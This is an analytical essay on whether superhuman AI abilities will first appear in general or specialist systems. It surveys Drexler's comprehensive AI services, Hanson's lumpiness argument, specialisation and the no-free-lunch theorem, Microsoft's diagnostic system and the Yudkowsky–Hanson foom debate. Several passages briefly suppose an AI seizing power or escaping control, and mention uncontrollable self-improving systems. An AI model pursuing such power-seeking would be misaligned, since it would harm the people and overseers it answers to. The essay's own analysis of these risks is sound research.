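# Whether the first superhuman AI abilities will appear in general or specialist systems

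## What counts as general, specialist and superhuman

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ widely in how many kinds of task they can perform. Stockfish, a chess program, plays better than any living person but can do nothing else. Frontier language models, the most capable current systems of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, can draft letters, write and repair computer programs, and attempt mathematical proofs. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), lists among AI's recent products hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

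Forecasters disagree about which kind of AI system will first surpass the best human experts at work such as science, hacking or strategy. Some expect it to be a broad model, while others expect a system built for one domain or some combination of the two. The answer matters for safety because it affects whether an AI that is superhuman at one dangerous skill will also be superhuman at others.

People who agree on all the facts can still answer this report's question differently because its terms are loosely defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement over when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human breadth) will arrive to differences in definition. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, explains that these differences now matter in practice because AI abilities have risen unevenly, so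 different definitions could be met at widely separated dates. If abilities had risen evenly, from schoolchild to PhD graduate, one system might have satisfied all the definitions at about the same time.

### Method, trained system and product

The word "general" can describe a learning method, a trained system or a product, and one of these can be general when another is not. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learns a board game by playing against itself. The same procedure worked for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but each training run produced a separate network that could play only one game. The method was therefore general, at least within board games, while each trained network was a specialist.

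Even AlphaZero's method is general only within limits. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, cite it as a "general" method that succeeds by exploiting strong structure shared by its tasks. The games it plays all have fixed rules, a fully visible board and a clear result. The paper also distinguishes how much engineers must know about a domain from how narrowly a system focuses on it. As computing power grows, the builders of a protein model may need to know less about proteins, but on this view their system still gains from working on proteins alone.

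Genewein and colleagues distinguish the learning method from the trained system on theoretical grounds. They use AIXI, a mathematical construction, as the ideal limit of machine intelligence. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training procedure rather than with a finished model.

A product's abilities can differ from those of the model inside it. A bank could use a general language model in a product that answers only questions about mortgages. The product would be narrow, but the model would still be general. A chat assistant that passed chess positions to Stockfish, a specialist chess engine, would look to its users like a general system with superhuman chess ability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, observe that the same model can have a very different profile depending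 on its environment and tools.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because developers often keep the inner workings private and the parts may not separate cleanly. The paper concedes that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on the software around it. This drawback is serious when deciding whether general or specialist systems became superhuman first, because a whole-system score cannot show whether the general model or a specialist component did the superhuman part.

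### Four classes, and how to sort a result into them

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. Developers train a foundation model once on broad data and then adapt it to many uses; language models are the familiar example. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular use. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that led to a reward, so the model needs no examples to imitate. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by acting on its surroundings, for instance by running programs or browsing the web.

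Whether a result counts as general or specialist depends on what developers trained the system's weights on, what they added at run time, and what else the system can do.

| Class | Training of the weights | Additions at run time | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist trained from scratch | One domain | None, or search within the domain | Nothing unrelated |
| Adapted specialist | Broad data, often with further training in one domain | Often search and an automatic checker | Little, as assembled |
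| General model alone | Broad data | Nothing beyond the request | Many unrelated tasks |
| Tool-using agent | Broad data | Other programs, sometimes specialist ones | Many unrelated tasks |

AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, belongs in the top row. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an adapted specialist. In it, a general language model proposes programs, an automatic scorer grades them, and a search procedure generates new candidates from the best ones. The language model can still write a letter, but the system as a whole produces only programs that a scorer can grade. A language model that answers exam questions from the prompt alone is a general model. With a browser and the ability to run code, it becomes a tool-using agent.

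Most of the difficult cases depend on what counts as the "same system". Developers now train their general models heavily on mathematics and programming with reinforcement learning, but that alone does not make the models specialists. If a proof came from the same weights that the developer offers for letters and spreadsheets, it counts for the general model. If the developer made a separate copy for mathematics and only that copy succeeded, the proof counts for an adapted specialist. If the developer does not disclose enough to tell, the class should remain unknown. When an agent wins at chess by calling Stockfish, the win counts for the tool-using agent, with a note that the superhuman play came from a specialist.

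### The Levels of AGI grid

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), also from Google DeepMind. The paper proposes a grid with performance down the side and generality across the top. From level 2 upwards, its percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English would compare it only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Level 0, which covers things that are not AI, is left out here.

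| Level | Bar to clear | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2 Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; language models on some tasks, such as short essays | None yet |
| 3 Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
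| 4 Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

The table does not show whether the first superhuman ability appeared in a general or a specialist system, even though the narrow side of its Superhuman row lists only specialists and the general side is empty. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so a model could have a dozen superhuman skills and still rank low in the general column. Morris and colleagues allow that even a Competent general system may be superhuman on some tasks. The narrow column also includes general language models, entered for the few tasks they did well. "Narrow" describes the scope of the tasks being rated, which may or may not be all that the system can do.

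The placements are also three years old, and Morris and colleagues themselves describe them as approximate. Genewein and colleagues (2026) describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI.

Morris and colleagues did not offer a benchmark or say what share of tasks a system must pass to count as general at a given level, though they expected the share to be very high but short of 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, credits the grid with making generality an explicit axis. It also says that the link between percentiles and levels is underspecified and that there is no set procedure for revisions.

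Later writers have been more willing to keep the performance rows than the two columns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses level 4, under its present name (originally "Virtuoso"), to mark the most capable systems that its safety plan covers. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace the two columns with five degrees of generality: a single task, a family of related tasks, several different domains, most human cognitive domains, and all of them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that this scale measures the number and variety of tasks a system masters, whereas the original sets a minimum standard of performance across tasks.

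On generality, they rate AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, at the first degree, Waymo's self-driving car at the second, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at the third. Claude with tools got the same generality rating as ChatGPT even though it scored higher on autonomy, effect on its surroundings and complexity of goals. So adding tools need not widen the range of domains a model can work in, even when it makes the model far more capable within them.

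Two other proposals do not use these levels. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores systems from 0% to 100% against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure how fast a system learns new tasks, because they argue that a checklist of acquired skills would never be complete. Learning speed is a reasonable target for research, but it is less useful for dating the first superhuman ability, which a system may have acquired slowly and at great expense.

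### How superhuman is superhuman?

Morris and colleagues use "superhuman" to mean better than 100% of people. Other writers use this word or a similar one for lower or higher standards, and four grades cover most uses.

The lowest grade is performance above the median expert. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading general-purpose models now exceed PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Even at this grade, the result depends heavily on who the experts are. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) places Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about two standard deviations above the human expert average on AIME 2025, but the AIME is an American competition whose contestants are strong school students, not research mathematicians.

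The next standard is performance above that of the best individual. AlphaFold meets it according to the 2023 paper, which ranks its predictions above those of the world's top scientists. Forecasters also use a broader standard, "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", for systems that match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A third grade is performance above the best team. Genewein and colleagues set their bar for superintelligence very high here: a system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do so across virtually every domain. They restrict those experts to the technology of 2010, because people with better tools are themselves more capable and the target would otherwise keep moving. (At the extreme, the humans could build a superintelligence and hand it the problem.)

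The last grade is achieving something no person has done, such as proving an open problem. Genewein and colleagues list a proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. This grade fits poorly with the others, because being first to a result does not show that a system is better than the best individual. Any good graduate student might have been able to prove a modest new theorem if they had thought to try. It is better to record novelty and difficulty separately.

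Whether general or specialist systems came first can depend on the grade used. At the level of the median skilled adult, the 2023 grid lists general language models for short essays and simple coding. At the level of the best individual, all its examples are specialists. The grade also affects when superhuman AI is said to have first appeared. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, which many people would call superhuman chess. The grid puts it at the 99th percentile and lists only later programs as Superhuman.

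Superhuman ability is easier to prove in the sort of domain where specialists compete, because such domains tend to have a recognised champion. Burnell and colleagues, who would test a broad sample of adults, prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's maximum as a reference point because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. To show that a system surpasses the best individual, researchers therefore need a recognised champion for it to beat, as there is in chess but not in letter-writing.

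Test conditions matter nearly as much as the grade. Burnell and colleagues want human participants to have the same tools as the AI, and point out that a system that takes six hours to do a one-minute job is much less useful, even if its answer is right. In 2023, Morris and colleagues left the question of tools open. They suggested that the answer may depend on the task, and that a self-driving car, for instance, should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids.

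Goldfeder and colleagues object to using human ability as the standard at all. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, since a program that beats him is no longer hard to write. Their objection is fair if the aim is to measure intelligence as such, but we need the human comparison to know when AI can outdo the people who would have to compete with it or restrain it.

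### A question that evidence can answer

Evidence can settle which of the four classes first reached a stated grade on a named task under stated conditions, and when, at least where developers disclose enough. The safety concern also raises the question of what else the same system could do at that grade on that date, which bears on whether dangerous abilities arrive together in one system or piecemeal.

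Some tasks, such as writing condolence letters, have no specialist system because nobody thought them worth one. If a general model is the first to become superhuman at such a task, that is weak evidence about which approach is stronger. Conversely, a list of milestones made up largely of games will favour specialists, because games have fixed rules and a clear result, which suit a purpose-built learner.

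## The case that specialist systems get there first

The fullest argument for specialists is still *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote it between 2016 and 2018, when much of the writing on AI risk pictured a single machine that improves itself until it outclasses humanity. Drexler thought this picture had little to do with how people build AI. The AI in use at the time performed bounded jobs, such as translation, speech recognition and web search, for a client. He called these jobs services and expected the collection to grow until it covered nearly every task people want done, at a superhuman level. He named the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

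### General ability without a general agent

Drexler starts by distinguishing learning from competence. We call children intelligent for learning quickly and experts intelligent for performing well. In a person the same brain does both, but AI developers routinely separate the two. A company can train a translation system for months, freeze it, and release copies that learn nothing more, so the copies need not contain the machinery that trained them. It can also pool the experience of many copies to train and test the next version, as a maker of self-driving cars does with millions of miles of driving.

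In Drexler's account, no single service is general, and generality comes from the ability to develop new ones. A general intelligence can take on new tasks, which means acquiring new capabilities. Building a capability involves several tasks: interpreting the request, choosing a design, training, testing, and fixing problems that appear in use. He argues that AI will gradually automate human tasks and, because AI research consists of human tasks, will gradually automate that too. A customer who wants something no existing service can do could then order a new service, so the services would be general as a collection. Better AI would also speed up the development of better AI without any system having to modify itself.

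He pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together and services cover the space like tiles. A request that falls in a gap goes to a slower and more expensive service underneath, such as a system that can learn a new task on demand. Full-scale AI development is the layer below that. Matching requests to services already looked feasible in 2018, when a published algorithm could find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million items in milliseconds on one processor.

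Drexler's services perform narrow tasks but may draw on broad knowledge. The best possible translation system, for example, might need superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, even though it only translates. It could be an adapted specialist or even a general model confined to translation. Drexler's argument therefore supports bounded tasks more strongly than narrow training, and in 2023 he revised his framework to allow for services built from large general models.

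### Would a single agent add anything?

Drexler considers two reasons why developers might end up with a single general agent anyway. The first is that self-improving AI would almost unavoidably become one. He answers that automated research improves AI without such an agent. The second is that a general agent would be too valuable to resist. He questions how much value it would add, since people want specific jobs done, such as driving cars, caring for patients and proving theorems, and none of these jobs needs every competence. A general agent would still need the equivalent of all the separate services, a way to coordinate them and the ability to develop new ones, so combining everything in one system would hide the complexity without reducing it.

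Keeping the parts separate lets engineers test a vision component on its own, reuse it elsewhere, compare competing versions, or set one system to find faults in another's proposals. Drexler also argues that optimising a system for a bounded task removes whatever does not serve that task, so the components would have no spare capacity to plan for world domination.

He also doubted that developers would get broad ability from end-to-end training, in which one network learns a whole job without separately designed stages. A driving system trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child running after a ball. A component that has learned about people in many settings, including playgrounds, would handle the case better, and other systems could use it too. At the time, skills transferred poorly even between similar video games, so he saw no reason to expect much benefit from training one undifferentiated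 network to drive, converse and do AI research.

Drexler expected powerful AI services to come before general agents. An AI that could improve itself into a general superintelligence would first have to be good at AI development, and its owners could use that skill to make ordinary products. He thought someone would probably still build general agents unless actively prevented, and that advanced services would make them easier to build.

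The best reply came from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), on his blog Thinking Complete, he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks do not split neatly into services. While writing his post, Ngo had to keep revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he could not see how an "understanding" service would pass that impression to an "essay-writing" service. He accepts that a capable AI may have modules, but he objects to modules whose roles people must specify or understand, because learned structures tend to work better. Rohin Shah likewise objected that end-to-end learning usually beats a structured approach once it becomes feasible.

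Ngo adds that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of their work. If many services need the same faculties, it may be more efficient to build them once, in one system that can also learn new tasks quickly. Something must also choose and combine the services. A coordinator able to do that for arbitrary tasks would need broad knowledge and long-range planning, so it would look much like the general agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo recognises that Drexler would presumably break the coordinator into services too, so their disagreement is about how much that would reduce performance. Peter McCluskey, another reader of Drexler's report, guessed that if people had to check each subtask in curing cancer, the cure might arrive hours or months later than it would from a single agent.

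Ngo still conceded much of the forecast. He found it plausible that services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them. For example, an AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough for most cases without understanding law as lawyers do.

General language models developed since 2019 are strong evidence against Drexler's doubts about training, because a single network now has the kind of breadth he thought developers would have to assemble from parts. His distinction between learning and competence has held up better, because developers generally still train a model, freeze its weights and then release it.

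### Lumps of innovation and lumps of work

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reached a similar conclusion from the history of technology. He asks how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he points to records of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. Speed and fuel efficiency rose fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. Likewise, in every academic field, including mathematics, the few most-cited papers receive only a modest share of all citations. Large ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work, which smooths progress further.

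Hanson extends the argument from innovations to tools. He says that in industry and education, most of the value lies in many specific tools and little in the most general ones. He expects the same of intelligence and thinks brains are clever mainly because they contain many powerful modules, none of them fully general. In another post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compares a human-level general AI to a nation. A small team can surprise its competitors with a Go program, he argues, because the product is narrow. A system that can do nearly every mental task in an economy has a scope more like a country's, and countries grow steadily from the work of many teams. He therefore expects no one team to get far ahead.

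*How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson's response to Drexler, also on Overcoming Bias, points out that the two are talking about different kinds of lumps. Hanson means the size of the steps by which ability improves, while Drexler means the amount of work one system must cover because dividing it would be inefficient. Either kind of lump can occur without the other. A general model that handles an enormous range of tasks could improve through thousands of small refinements, and a single breakthrough could produce a superhuman program that does only one thing. Smooth innovation is therefore evidence against a sudden leap by one team, but it does not show that the first superhuman system will be a specialist. Hanson's claim about tools bears on that more directly.

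Hanson applies the economics of "make or buy", which explains why firms produce some things and buy others, to the question of how tasks will be lumped together. Making something in-house makes sense when it needs close coordination with the firm's central decisions, or when a contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise smaller producers tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms, but Hanson says most scholars no longer think unregulated firms would become huge. He suspects that Drexler's critics are repeating the mistake with software, and he notes that even the best machine-learning systems of the time had a lot of internal structure.

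The firm analogy favours specialist models less than it first appears to. If legal, medical and engineering services all need to understand language, they can each buy that ability from the same supplier. Many small firms would then depend on a few general models, which fits both the make-or-buy argument and Ngo's point about shared faculties.

Hanson said he would change his mind if he saw examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or a dataset showing that some class of AI software has unusually general and lumpy gains. He also thought in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Genewein and colleagues say general models have since become superhuman in many respects, which makes that forecast look much too long. This progress is weaker evidence against his claim about small steps, because many small improvements can still happen quickly.

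### Specialisation and the no-free-lunch theorem

The 2026 version of the case, by Goldfeder and three colleagues, rests more on limited resources than on how software is organised. One of them is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a prominent critic of relying on language models. The four begin by arguing that human intelligence is not general. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving about and interpreting what they see, and poor at much else. This helps explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is hard for computers while chess, which people find hard, is comparatively easy for them. On this view, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

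Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that this confuses general with universal intelligence. Hassabis argues that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is a fair answer about brains, but it has little bearing on AI, because a system could be far from universal and still outdo every human at medicine, law and physics together.

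For a mathematical argument they turn to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Take a finite set of possible solutions and a finite set of scores. A problem *f* is any way of assigning a score to every solution. A search algorithm tries *m* different solutions, one after another, and sees the score of each. For any two algorithms *a* and *b*, and any sequence *d* of *m* scores,

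Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over every possible problem *f*. Averaged over all problems with equal weight, every algorithm does equally well.

A small example shows why. Three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, which gives eight possible fillings, and you want to find a 1 quickly. Whatever order you open them in, you find a 1 in the first box in four fillings, in the second in two more and in the third in one more, and the remaining filling has no 1. No order is therefore better than another across all eight. Now suppose you know that there is exactly one 1 and that it is never in the right-hand box. Leaving that box until last works better because it fits the way the boxes were filled. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude from the theorem that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its problems.

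The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions suited to its problems, but it leaves open how broad a range of problems one good set of assumptions can serve. It therefore doesn't establish that specialists have an advantage. Averaged over all problems, specialists and generalists both do no better than guessing, but nearly all the problems in that average are patternless assignments of scores that nobody wants solved. The problems people care about share structure. For instance, similar inputs often lead to similar results, and large systems are often built from repeated parts. One assumption can fit proteins, weather and language at once.

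Their argument from finite resources does more work. If a fixed amount of energy has to cover more and more tasks, the amount per task falls towards zero, and a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat it. This holds if nothing learned on one task helps with another. Suppose instead that a developer has a budget *B*, spends a share *s* on skills useful for every task, and divides the rest equally among *n* tasks. Each task then benefits from

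*sB* + (1 − *s*)*B*/*n*,

which falls towards *sB* as *n* grows. With a hundred times a specialist's budget, the general developer needs a shared portion of only 1% to draw level. This toy calculation is generous to the general system, since it treats money spent on shared skills as being as useful for protein folding as money spent on proteins. But it shows that the answer depends on how much tasks overlap and how much money each side has.

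Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but they emphasise "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for space in a network or pull its weights in conflicting directions. AlphaFold is their main example of what a system can achieve by concentrating on one task, and their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. They allow an exception for a broad system that specialises internally, for example by sending each query to a different subset of its weights. Some large language models already work this way. Since developers train and release such a network as one system, its successes would count as those of a general model, so by allowing the exception they concede much of the claim that specialist systems will get there first.

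They propose that the field aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. To build it, they favour learning from unlabelled data and using world models, which predict how a situation will develop so that a system can plan. Like Drexler, they want learning to be broad and the resulting competence to be focused. For someone concerned about takeover, a single learner that could quickly become the best at anything would be at least as worrying as a general model, even if it held only one skill at a time.

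### Microsoft and medical superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman has argued for building superintelligence one domain at a time. He co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, which launched a superintelligence team in November 2025. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the aim as systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific". In a Reuters interview, which HotNews.ro carried under the title *AI ne va crește speranța de viață*, Suleyman said Microsoft was not trying to build a generalist with unlimited abilities, because he doubted that anyone could control autonomous, self-improving systems. He wanted specialised models, such as AlphaFold, with superhuman performance and "practically no" existential risk, and thought medical superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

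That is mainly an argument about what companies should build, and it could be right even if general models arrive first. Microsoft was also hedging, since its plan included frontier models of its own, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). In January 2026 Suleyman still put limiting a system's abilities and autonomy ahead of aligning its goals, The News International reported in *Microsoft AI chief questions how safe current AI really is*. In February he made a much broader forecast, telling the Financial Times that AI was on track for human-level performance in most, if not all, professional tasks, and would fully automate most white-collar work done at a computer within 12 to 18 months, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft May Launch Its Own AI Model This Year*.

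Microsoft's main example is MAI-DxO, an adapted specialist for diagnosis in which general models play a panel of doctors. One asks questions, another orders tests and a third challenges the conclusions. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*, reported that in its first result the system solved 85.5% of difficult cases with OpenAI's o3 model, while doctors who could not search the web or consult colleagues solved an average of 20%.

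A fuller study, published in *Science* in 2026, used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 325 emergency-department cases. On the journal cases the system reached 83%, as Tabletowo reported in *Czy AI zastąpi lekarzy?*, while doctors scored 36% with access to the web and medical literature and 22% without. But Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* gives the figures for the underlying models on their own:

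| Underlying model | Alone, with a short prompt | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |

GPT-5 alone accounts for about 43 of the 47 points by which the system beat doctors who had reference material. But Microsoft's layer cut the cost of a case by about $3,000, from roughly $8,400, and helped GPT-5.5 and the weaker Gemini model far more than GPT-5. It made almost no difference on emergency cases with either OpenAI model. Microsoft replies that gains shrink as scores approach the theoretical maximum, and that the system is meant to improve both cost and accuracy.

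The doctors were general practitioners and internists working alone on cases that would normally go to specialists or teams, so the study is not evidence of performance above the best human experts. It does show that the leading industrial example of domain-specific superintelligence gets most of its ability from general models. Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic are developing a healthcare model, due in 2027, that could be a better test if they compare it with general models from the same time.

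### What the specialist view predicts

Each version of the argument implies something that observers can check.

| Prediction | Source of the argument | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist is first to beat the best humans at a given task, and general models follow | Drexler; Goldfeder and colleagues | A general model wins where well-funded specialists were also trying |
| With equal computing power, removing unrelated tasks from training improves the result | Goldfeder and colleagues | Unrelated training helps or makes no difference |
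| Many separate tools automate AI research before one system can do most of it | Drexler | One general model takes over most steps of the work |
| No producer stays far ahead across many kinds of work | Hanson | One team gains a broad and lasting lead |
| Domain-specific additions remain valuable as general models improve | Suleyman | Their advantage disappears with newer models |

The first prediction is the most direct, though testing it requires tasks on which both kinds of system had a serious chance. The third is easy to misjudge because Drexler's finished collection would include a service that coordinates the others behind one seamless interface, so from outside it could look just like a general agent. To tell them apart, testers would have to remove the separately trained components and see whether the remaining model could still do the work.

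## The case that general systems get there first

The argument for general systems starts from a distinction in *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) between two ways a system can become good at a task. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system specifically for each task. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can take on new tasks with little or no task-specific training because it carries over what it learned from other tasks.

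Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity, a powerful and general technology that people still have to adapt to each task separately. His example of the generalisation-based approach is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in a text. It then set records on other language tasks without fine-tuning. People generalise in a similar way. Neither evolution nor childhood trains anyone in company law, but both supply skills that carry over to it, such as seeing what different situations have in common.

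### Work that offers little data

Ngo expected the task-based approach to make a lot of progress wherever developers can collect plenty of data. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the generalisation-based approach did, and he thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. His argument for generalisation is about jobs where nobody can collect enough data.

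His main example is running a company. A chief executive sets strategy, hires people and writes speeches. How to do any of this well depends on the industry, the firm's culture, its competitors and the governments it deals with, and on how they will all change over decades. Developers can't simulate all of that the way they simulate a board game. They can't rely on the records of real chief executives either, because reinforcement learning often needs billions of training steps even for much simpler tasks.

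Ngo accepts that a huge engineering effort, helped by task-based AIs, might eventually succeed. But he expects developers to train a system well before then on quite different tasks with plentiful data, such as following instructions in a simulated world. That system would apply the planning and learning skills it gained there to the company. He says much the same about entrepreneurs, policymakers and scientists who change how their field thinks.

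In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 podcast interview, Ngo argued that a system in a narrow domain can get by on memorised rules of thumb, while one that faces long tasks, varied situations or scarce data has to draw more from less experience. He therefore expected AI to beat people at a wide range of five-minute or one-hour tasks before it could do the strategically important work that takes six months or a year.

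Even if Ngo is right, specialist systems could be first to many superhuman abilities, because the best human performance is easiest to beat where data is plentiful. General systems would be first at long, open-ended work, including strategy, which would help an AI trying to seize power far more than driving would.

His distinction also differs from the one between general and specialist systems. A developer could train a single network on a thousand tasks, one by one. The resulting model would be general, but all its skills would be task-based, and it might still be unable to run a company. Developers train general models heavily on programming and mathematics, so a record in either field is weak evidence of generalisation. It would be much stronger evidence if a model set a record at something its developers had not trained it for.

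### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that DeepMind's latest program, which could only play Go, supported his side of a debate with Hanson about general AI that began in 2008. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thought a single AI might suddenly leap far ahead of everything else, which the two men called "foom". Hanson expected no team to get far ahead. He thought AI's abilities would depend mostly on accumulated knowledge and on special-purpose components that companies would sell to one another. Yudkowsky put more weight on architecture, the basic design of the system that does the learning.

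Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and they first learned from games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, with no hand-designed features and no human games. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself and became the strongest version yet.

Yudkowsky took this to show that centuries of human Go theory were unnecessary, since the program improved when DeepMind discarded it. DeepMind also had not needed a market of component suppliers. Within about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" and that Go lends itself to self-play. But he thought that if broad AI were going to need many domain-specific parts, narrow AI should not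 already look this simple.

Hanson replied that computer science has long produced simple, general tools that are superhuman at particular tasks. Computers sort lists better than anyone, for example, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool and doubted that it was close to the last one needed. In his experience, programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. One strong system that relies mainly on one simple tool is therefore little evidence of what a broad system would require.

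Hanson has the better argument about general systems. AlphaGo Zero is what Ngo calls a task-based system. It learned only Go, by playing about five million games against itself with fixed rules and no hidden information, so its success can't show that one system will do many things well. It does show that a superhuman specialist doesn't need specialised parts, which counts against Hanson's picture of the software industry.

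The method, though not the trained network, proved more general than some readers expected. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that it would suit chess, where fast conventional search seemed hard to beat. Less than two months later, DeepMind reported that the method's successor, AlphaZero, had beaten the chess engine Stockfish. The commenter estimated, however, that AlphaZero had used thousands of times more processing power.

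Hanson and his critics partly agreed on what would settle the matter. A reader who leaned towards Hanson said he would move towards Yudkowsky if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson called this a reasonable statement of the most relevant kind of evidence.

After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented on Yudkowsky's post that he thought much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, because a simple, standard architecture with a lot of computing power had beaten more specialised algorithms without any fine-tuning, then improved substantially within a year just by getting bigger. He was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead, though a year after commenting he judged that GPT-3 had led by a year or two. He also noted that GPT-3 fell short of the best systems on many individual tasks, and he expected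 it to beat everything else only across a whole collection of tasks with no fine-tuning allowed. GPT-3 was therefore good evidence that a general model could handle a wide range of tasks, but much weaker evidence that one would be first to beat the best humans at any particular task.

The GPT models also count against part of Yudkowsky's argument. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the two men's predictions, points out that developers train models like GPT-4 on a significant fraction of everything people have written, so the most general systems depend on the human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero could discard. It also cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who credited GPT-4's gains over GPT-3 to many small improvements, as Hanson would have expected. Yudkowsky has since claimed that he argued during the debate for architectures that generalise across domains, but the scorer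 could find no unambiguous prediction that simple architectures would do so.

One commenter on the scoring gave Yudkowsky the point on very general architectures and Hanson the points on computing power and massive investment. That seems fair, but the point about architectures matters more for the order in which superhuman abilities arrive.

### General methods and general systems

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In several fields, researchers built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from general methods that used far more computing power. In chess, deep search beat programs built around human ideas of good play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat those that relied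 on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. During a single project, researchers have a roughly fixed amount of it, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add expert knowledge. Over a longer period, the amount grows enormously, and methods that can use the extra computation overtake those that can't. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation increases.

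Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" favours general methods, but the systems in its chess, Go and speech recognition examples were all specialists. A company that followed his advice could still train one large network on proteins and another on weather. The essay supports the case for general systems only if training on many subjects at once also works better than training on one.

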